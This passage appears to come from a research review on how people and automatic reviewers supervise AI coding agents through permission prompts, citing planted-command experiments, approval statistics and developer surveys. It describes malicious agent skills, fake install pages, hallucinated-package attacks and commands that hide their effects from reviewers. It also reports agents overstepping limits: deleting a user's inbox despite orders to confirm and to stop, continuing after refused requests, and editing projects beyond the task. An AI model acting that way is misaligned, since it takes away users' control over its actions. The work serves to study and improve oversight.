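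The most useful check would have been to read the steps before running them, find out what they would download and from whom, and compare that with what the skill was supposed to do. Automatic scanners now attempt something similar. VirusTotal (2026) designed its skill summaries to report whether a skill downloads and runs outside code, whatever the skill claims to do. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first identify which abilities a skill's stated purpose requires, so that it can detect when a document-processing skill unexpectedly runs commands.

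A quarter of the 180 skills whose contents Gao and colleagues studied told the agent how to prepare the computer, mostly by installing packages and setting up access keys, so an installation step alone would not have exposed DeepSeek-Claw. Users have to judge the source of the download, which is harder than noticing that there is one. A simple test would be to look for the same instructions on the supposed maker's website, which doesn't require understanding the command.

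The same test works on fake web pages. The CERT-EU brief also describes criminals who imitated the installation pages of Claude Code and Google's Gemini command-line agent, and pushed the imitations up the search results. Visitors who followed the instructions ran a command that installed a program for stealing information. The fake pages' addresses only resembled the real ones, so visitors could have detected the imitations by reading the address carefully or by starting from the company's main site instead of a search engine.

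ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares an earlier wave of harmful skills to ClickFix, a fraud in which a page persuades people to run the attacker's command themselves. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading and social media tools and came with convincing documentation. An attacker can produce good documentation with very little effort, especially now that a language model can write it, even though it normally suggests a careful author.

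These incidents establish that the deception is in use but, like O'Reilly's test on ClawHub, they don't give a catch rate.

A command can be dangerous even when no attacker wrote it. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by typing a name into a command, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices a recurring invented name can register it and fill the package with harmful code. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent names. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and checked the recommended packages against the public registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. They counted 205,474 different invented names.

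The models in that experiment are old, and current ones may invent far fewer names. The experiment also measured what models recommend, not what people install. If nobody has registered an invented name, the installation fails and does no harm. A successful installation is the dangerous case, because it shows only that somebody has registered the name. A user who sees the name in a permission prompt would have to check who publishes the package and how long it has existed.

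### When the agent does not follow the text

Users also rely on written instructions to restrain agents, but these can fail even when users write them themselves. In early 2026 a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and did not stop when she told it to. Yan recounts the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) as a sign that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

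This incident illustrates the difference between a request and a control, though it can't show how often such failures happen. "Confirm before acting" was text for the model to interpret. If the software around the agent had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button, the messages would have survived even if the model had misread or lost the instruction. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) notes that the companies' own guides describe rules files as advice that the agent is not guaranteed to follow.

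*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in a project's file into automatic checks outside the model. Agents complied with 67.0% of the rules when they had them only as text, and with 88.3% when the outside checks were added. In a second experiment cited in the paper, agents that received no reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs. That policy was in a separate file that agents did not load automatically.

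Updating a rule appears to improve compliance with it. Cai and colleagues examined 160 rule changes and found that the project files' average compliance with the rule rose from 49% before the change to 72% after. The study had no comparison group, and a developer who writes a new rule may well tidy the existing code by hand at the same time, so the agent's work may not explain the whole increase.

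Agents can also follow outdated instructions too readily. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* summarises an experiment in which Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex instruction files that no longer matched the project's code. The agents followed the stale file in about 90% of their choices. When the researchers added one sentence to correct this, the share of choices that agreed with the actual code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Adding such a sentence is an easy precaution for anyone who has copied a rules file and does not expect to look at it again.

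## Claude Code: approval records and a planted dangerous command

There is a measured catch rate for permission prompts, but not for copied instructions. Anthropic published it in August 2026, along with records of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows an example prompt for running a project's tests, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and options to approve it once, approve it and stop asking about that command, switch to the automatic reviewer, or refuse. Many of the most harmless actions cause no prompt, including reading files inside the project and running shell commands on a built-in list of read-only ones.

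Manual mode was the default when Anthropic collected most of its figures. In August 2026 the company began replacing it with auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. An approval rate measured today would therefore come mostly from people who chose to keep answering prompts.

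### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither article gives the number of prompts or the period covered, and Anthropic does not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing, or the people still answering prompts in August may have differed from those in March.

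Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97% suggests that many users approve prompts without thinking. That may well be true, but attentive users would also approve nearly everything if harmful prompts were rare.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which is better evidence that something is wrong with the prompts, since people evidently don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. Still, the two rates measure different decisions. The programmer who objected to the PDF library rejected a plan because she preferred another library, not because the plan was dangerous. Plans are also written in ordinary language and arrive before the work starts, when the user expects to make a choice. The 39% rejection rate indicates that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they would notice a harmful step in one.

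### Rules that remove the prompt

Many users see only some of manual mode's prompts because they have written standing rules that allow certain kinds of shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A rule like this can be safe, for example if it allows only a program that tidies the layout of code. But Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. An agent that may run any Python code can delete a folder with a short script, so the company considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Some of the people who wrote them may have thought they were approving one harmless tool.

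The base for the 5% and 43% figures is unclear. If they are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who had written a shell rule had written one of these very broad ones. If they are shares of the users with a rule, about 24% of active users had a broad one. Either way, many users had turned off the prompts for the commands that can do the most damage.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines two very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" on the test command saves a rule for that command in that one project. The 62% includes both people who did this once and people who never see a prompt.

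The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative. Anthropic recommends this mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't reach the rest of the user's computer, and some of these sessions presumably ran there. Rules that refuse an action still apply in bypass mode. Claude Code also won't automatically approve a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, unless the user has turned this protection off. But nearly everything else in those sessions runs without an approval prompt, so even attentive users can't catch problems by reading prompts.

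### Experience, automatic approval and interruptions

People use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

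Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and therefore rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the first trend counts sessions and the second counts turns across all sessions, so they don't show how often people interrupted in the sessions where they had turned approvals off. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks that need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

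The most experienced users in the data were also unusually heavy users. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study came out on February 18 must have averaged about five sessions a day, so some of the difference between these users and beginners may have existed from the start.

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that most interruptions had little to do with danger. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, and the published list of reasons is incomplete. The 9% interruption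 rate measures how involved users are, not the rate at which they catch dangerous actions.

By May 2026 Anthropic was more doubtful about this style of supervision. *How we contain Claude across products* calls it fallible, because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent has gone off course. This gets harder as agents write more complicated commands and as people run several agents at once. The article also reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly didn't follow the agent's reasoning during a run, which is another reason to doubt that switching off approvals leads to careful monitoring.

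### One dangerous command per session

None of these records can supply a catch rate, so Anthropic ran an experiment with planted commands.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the text on the screen had changed.

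Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Chance can't explain much of the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 16% for the testers and about 87% to 91% for the reviewer.

The reviewer has some advantages over a person. In the version Anthropic described in March, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so misleading text there can't directly influence its decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one flagged. The model also has no coding task of its own to finish.

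The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation. It is more relevant to agents than the brain scans of people looking at security warnings, because the testers were making actual approval decisions.

Anthropic does not report how many testers had seen 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared, but it can't have been much more than 300. If only 5% of a larger group had caught it, more than 17% of the other testers would have had to catch it for the overall rate to reach 13.6%. The 5% rate is therefore based on roughly 15 refusals or fewer. That makes the exact figure uncertain, but a real decline in the catch rate is likely unless this group was very small.

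The decline may also have causes other than fatigue. A tester who gets through 50 prompts before the planted one may approve things quickly, or may have had a task that needed many routine commands. These differences wouldn't matter if the researchers chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random and every session was long enough to include the late positions, but the article doesn't describe how they chose it.

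Another missing number is how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If those refusals fell just as steeply, the testers may have become more willing to approve everything while still being able to recognise danger, which would resemble the change of criterion that Caruso and colleagues found when targets became rare. If those refusals stayed the same, the testers had become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of prompts, so a tester who refuses 5% of clearly dangerous commands refuses them only slightly more often than the average user refuses prompts of any kind.

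The reviewer's false alarms also matter, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If the August version had a similar false-alarm rate, it did not catch 89% by blocking commands indiscriminately.

### What the testers caught that the reviewer missed

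A safety case could include both an automatic reviewer and an attentive user, in the hope that one catches what the other misses. The experiment roughly tests this. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number of commands that both stopped and the number that both allowed.

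| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them (about 5%). If the testers' errors had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%). A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but that calculation treats every trial as independent, and many testers may have seen the same few commands.

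If the two checks missed commands independently, their combined miss rate would be 0.110 × 0.864 = 0.095, and about 100 of the 1,053 commands would have got past both. In fact 110 did. The difference is small only because the testers caught so little. Adding them to the reviewer reduced the overall miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, less than half the reduction expected under independence.

The overlap has a few possible explanations. Some of the commands may have looked less dangerous than others, both to people and to the model. When Anthropic examined the reviewer's earlier misses on real actions, it found that in most cases the model had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) might seem to permit overwriting the project's history. A person could easily make the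 same mistake. A few of the planted commands may also have been acceptable in context, and if so, allowing them was correct. Anthropic has not published the commands, so outsiders can't check.

The 5% figure depends on only six refusals, so its margin of error is wide, from about 2% to 11%. It also doesn't reflect how the product works, because Claude Code in auto mode doesn't normally ask the user about actions that the reviewer allows. Even those six commands would have run. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Users who see prompts only then might take them more seriously than the testers did, but the experiment didn't test this.

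### Reasons to distrust the 13.6%

Anthropic benefits when people stop answering prompts, so a low catch rate for humans was a convenient result. The company sells the reviewer and published the experiment in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The same announcement reports that customers on its business plans who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes the result somewhat more credible, but without a published protocol or dataset, another group can't repeat the study.

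The article calls the participants "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Someone who tests software for a living may not know shell commands as well as someone who writes it. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, found it easy to believe that confirmation fatigue is real and that the reviewer does better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of an agent.

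The testers were also working on someone else's files, and they may reasonably have assumed that a study wouldn't let them destroy anything important. As with browser warnings, this probably made them less careful than they would be at work. In the bank experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, people logging in to their own accounts were 17 percentage points more likely to heed the warning than participants as a whole. The testers' catch rate would reach about 31% if real stakes raised it by the same number of points, or about 19% if they raised it in the same proportion. These are crude adjustments from a different task, but they suggest that users would still miss most dangerous commands at work unless the artificial setting mattered far more here than in the bank experiment.

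The rarity of dangerous commands in real use probably has the opposite effect. Every tester received one within a single session, whereas a real user may go for weeks without seeing one. Testers who knew they were being evaluated may also have been more alert than usual, or more anxious to finish the job.

A browser game gives some idea of how well people catch dangerous commands when they know to look for them. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of them. But they missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. That catch rate of about 88% is almost the same as the automatic reviewer's in Anthropic's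 experiment.

The game's players chose to take part, many probably came from a programmers' forum, and the commands were not the ones Anthropic used, so the game is not a controlled study. Still, a difference between 88% and 13.6% is hard to explain by knowledge alone. Many of Anthropic's testers would probably have recognised the dangerous command if they had been looking for one.

Players' vigilance also led to false alarms. They blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time, and only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Someone this suspicious at work would constantly stop the agent, so a warning to be careful is unlikely to keep users catching threats at the game's rate for long.

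### Harm that the command does not reveal

The experiment planted only one kind of harm, a command that looks dangerous when you read it. The game suggests that people are much worse at catching other kinds. Players missed 35.0% of the commands that read credentials or otherwise went beyond the task, about three times their miss rate for obviously destructive commands. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the prompt, contained the script.

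Sometimes even careful reading of a command doesn't show what it will delete. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to remove old build files and build the software again. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one of their two example projects it removes only the build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and the whole history of changes. The permission prompt could be identical in both projects.

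Automatic reviewers have the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command called a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With six existing safeguards, between 35% and 94% of these tasks ended in harm. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project first and then judges what it did, which reduced the figure to 7.8%. (One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but with a different company's model as the judge, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product.)

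Anthropic's 89% therefore can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of harm either. The March version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on requests that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. That version missed 81.0% of the actions that should have been blocked. More than a third of the test's actions were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer never examines. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 70.3% of those that should have been blocked, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's figures to the different workload and do not think the results contradict each other.

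A user might judge such requests better than the reviewer, because she knows which old files she meant. The experiment can't show whether she would, since recognizing a clearly dangerous command doesn't require that knowledge. But if people who are busy with a task approve 86% of plainly dangerous commands, they probably wouldn't catch most of the subtle ones in the same stream of prompts.

### Flagged sessions from real work

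Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, on people's own projects. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 meant something reversible on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

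Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of the flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison is much weaker than it appears. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 sessions in each mode contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all of those harmful sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other for many reasons, such as session length. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged or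 how many there were in total.

Users also choose their mode according to the work. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. One engineer quoted in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of Anthropic customer stories, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which an error can reach severity 7. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode sessions may be longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

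Claude Code may have run a harmful action in a manual session without prompting the user, because the action matched a standing rule. Half of command-line users had written such rules. The 6.3% could therefore reflect careless approvals, broad rules or riskier work, and the published figures don't separate them.

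## What developers say about approving agent actions

Claude Code's records show how users answered each prompt, but not whether they read it first. Two groups of researchers asked developers about this in 2026. Surveys can show what developers look at, where they think they set limits, and whether those who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. They can't measure what share of harmful actions developers catch, because even honest developers can't report the ones they approved without noticing.

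### Who reads the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to design a survey that 115 people completed. They put the questions about permissions to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap. Some said they look at only one part of the prompt, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

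More of the same respondents described themselves as careful when the question was more general. In another part of the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 of the 107 claimed this without also claiming to read requests carefully. These developers may have meant that they notice the type of request and read only the risky ones, which would be sensible. Still, the number of developers who seem careful clearly depends a lot on the question's wording.

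In the interviews, one developer who checked each request called it exhausting. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the goal of working faster. A third was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. That's reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing they would mind losing.

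Most developers said they check requests more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%), or when they didn't expect the request (63.6%). Nearly a third (30.8%) said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only actions.

Checking "read-only" requests less carefully saves developers a lot of effort, but they may approve a harmful one. Although reading a file can't damage it, an agent that reads a password can leak it.

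### What they say they would never allow

In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email or other personal information. Administrator (root or sudo) access to the computer was ruled out by 56.1%. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, but 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it than other actions. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand.

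Developers' approval depended on the task as well as the type of action. Two thirds (67.3%) were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit what they had asked the agent to do. But an agent can go beyond its task without making such a request. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

An agent may keep pursuing the same goal after a user refuses a request. One interviewee who was debugging with Codex refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had done that or found a legitimate alternative. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. A "no" button doesn't show whether the user means "don't open my password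 file" or the much broader "don't do anything that requires my password".

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In the second survey, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both code review and permission prompts. They ran the survey in August and September, recruiting mainly through LinkedIn and the paid research site Prolific. One question was how often developers approved seven types of agent action "without close review". For using the internet, outside services or connected tools, 36% said they did so often or very often, the highest share for any of the seven types. For reading secrets or other sensitive files, the share was 21%.

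In total, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. If their habits for each type were independent, at least 81% would have done so at these rates. The gap suggests that some developers do this for several types while others do it for none. An average can therefore hide large differences between users, which is a problem for a safety case that has to cover all of them.

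About half of the respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Even so, 61% of them (64 of 105) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest (65 of 97).

The researchers express this difference as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. The odds were 64/41, or 1.56, for the careful code reviewers and 65/32, or 2.03, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.77, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so the odds for careful reviewers could be anywhere from less than half those of the others to about 40% higher. The two habits may still be related, but the survey does show that many people who say they review code carefully also say they let actions through.

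Developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. The researchers think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check. This was one of many comparisons, though, and developers who consulted documentation while reviewing code approved the reading of secrets without close review more often.

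Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were about 1.6 times as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review. In this group, 70% (103 of 147) did so, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none. The odds ratio, which compares odds rather than percentages, is about 3, with a confidence interval from 1.46 to 6.38.

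The survey doesn't establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. The odds ratio fell only to 2.76 when Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they were recruited, but they didn't measure workload or type of task. They also surveyed people only once, so they can't tell which came first. People who approve prompts quickly may run into more incidents. The researchers treat all these associations as exploratory and don't claim causation.

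Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval of the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy went with more approval without close review. They found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of the 110 pairs they tested. The link with approval may be partly circular, because approving actions quickly is one way of giving an agent autonomy.

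Sixty-five of the respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types, they also reported approving more without close review than the other respondents did. Developers therefore can't assume in a safety case that users become more careful when the stakes are higher.

Some of this approval was probably harmless, since a developer doesn't need to study a familiar, low-risk command. The survey also had no question about which actions people had already allowed through standing rules. Still, requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard, used by 63%, while only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Many developers therefore rely on these prompts and have no record to check afterwards if they miss something.

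### "Never" and "often"

The two surveys' findings on secrets seem to conflict. In one, 61.7% of respondents said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, while in the other, 21% said they often approve requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

Both figures could be accurate even for a single group of people, because they add up to only 83%, so the 21% could all be people who never claimed to have such a boundary. The surveys also sampled different groups. More than half of the first survey's respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, while nearly two thirds of the second's lived in the United States, and neither sample was random.

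The questions also differ. "Would you ever grant this?" is about a principle, and developers probably think of customer records or a bank password when they answer it. "How often do you approve this without close review?" is about their habits in the past month or a typical recent month, so they may think of a file of test passwords that the agent needs to run the program.

Researchers would have to ask the same people both questions to find a contradiction or, better, watch what they do. I would guess that some would not meet their own standard, because a person can't enforce a boundary in a prompt they haven't read.

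### Commands that hide their effects

Reading the approval prompt may not be enough either, because many prompts give very little information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. They judged that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved actions automatically, for example with a bypass mode, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both.

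Even a careful reader could have misjudged the 31 uninformative prompts. Some of the commands run code that the prompt doesn't display, as "make clean && make" does. One report concerned "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever is in the file setup.py. The researchers also cite "cargo build", a routine command for building software written in Rust. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build can change the user's settings and read their SSH key, which gives access to other computers.

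*Shall We Approve?* points out that a request to edit a file specifies the changes, which makes file edits easier to judge. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that most approval prompts showed a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as diffs, mostly accompanied file edits. Some products only asked whether to allow the action, without showing the command.

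Longer commands aren't necessarily clearer. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrapped the edit in a script that also handled errors and checked the result. The approval prompt had an option to stop asking about "sed -i", the part of the script that makes the edit. Choosing it would have let Codex edit any file with that command without asking.

The researchers also built 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Codex asked for approval in all 11, but its prompts showed the command and not the damage, so they would have given a user no good reason to refuse. No people took part, so the test didn't measure how many would have approved.

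The figure of 105 out of 290 reports is a share of published problems, so it doesn't measure how often user review fails. People write about an agent that wiped their drive, but rarely about an approval prompt that worked. The reports also leave out harm that nobody noticed, and 83 of them describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm.

### Would better prompts help?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name doesn't reveal the raw invoices, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing what the agent did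 earlier.

Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
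| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Only 20 people saw each kind of prompt, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

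The catch rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because half of the requests were malicious and reviewing them was the volunteers' only job. Even under these conditions, volunteers using the best prompt approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. At that pace, reading 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14, and a developer who already finds prompts exhausting may not take that long.

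A consequence statement also has to be correct. The volunteers saw statements the researchers knew were correct, but in a real product, software would have to work out the consequences. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A user who trusts the statement could easily approve one of the violations it missed.

### Which way the answers are probably wrong

People tend to describe their security habits as better than they are. *Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared survey answers about software updates with records from over 500,000 computers. People who saw an update message in the survey said they would install the update within a week, but most real users took a few weeks. Respondents who were asked what they would recommend to a friend said to update immediately.

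The survey answers partly matched what people did. People who usually updated quickly did so both in the survey and in reality, although the link looked stronger in the survey. The answers didn't match behavior for details of the message, such as its length or whether it mentioned a restart. By analogy, developers are probably right that they check deletions more closely than reads, but they may exaggerate the difference. Their opinions about which details of a prompt they notice deserve less trust.

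Technical knowledge doesn't stop people from misreporting what they check. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), 55 people working in IT said that how long ago a website's certificate had expired affected their trust in it, but only 36 of them had inspected the certificate. *I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) reports that anonymity doesn't remove this bias either. The scale it introduces to measure the bias applies only to people without a computer science background, and nobody has measured how large the bias is for developers answering questions about agents.

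In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but survey respondents may have overstated their understanding, because ticking "full understanding" is easy and an interviewer can ask follow-up questions.

Other errors could make developers look more careless than they are. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people with bad experiences of agents may have been more willing to respond. Respondents who rush through a form and tick "often" in every row would have the same effect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues discarded 251 suspiciously fast responses, and their result about incidents held when they also excluded the 12 remaining people who gave the same answer for all seven types of action.

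Developers who say they approve by default are more believable than those who say they read carefully, since developers have little reason to invent a bad habit. The true share who approve by default is probably at least the reported 20.6%, and the true share who read carefully is probably at most the reported 47.7%.

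## Non-programmers supervising an assistant through a simulated day

Assistants that send messages, book travel and read bank accounts show permission prompts to people who have never opened a terminal. Yan tested how well such people supervise an assistant and whether they do better with rules they wrote themselves. The experiment ran in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Yan registered the hypotheses, exclusion criteria and main analyses before collecting the data.

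### Eighteen actions and three designs

Participants supervised a scripted assistant through one imaginary day. It sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the trip plans in the evening. Every participant encountered the same 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as adding the trip to the calendar or booking a $35 ride to the airport.

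The other seven actions were overreach. The assistant proposed to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read recent bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was going travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, but did not indicate which actions went beyond the task.

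In the first design, 34 people approved or refused every action themselves. In the second, 44 people had an automatic reviewer, which had judged each action before the study began. It let eight required actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Unlike the reviewer in Claude Code, it could not block anything, so only the participant could stop an overreach action.

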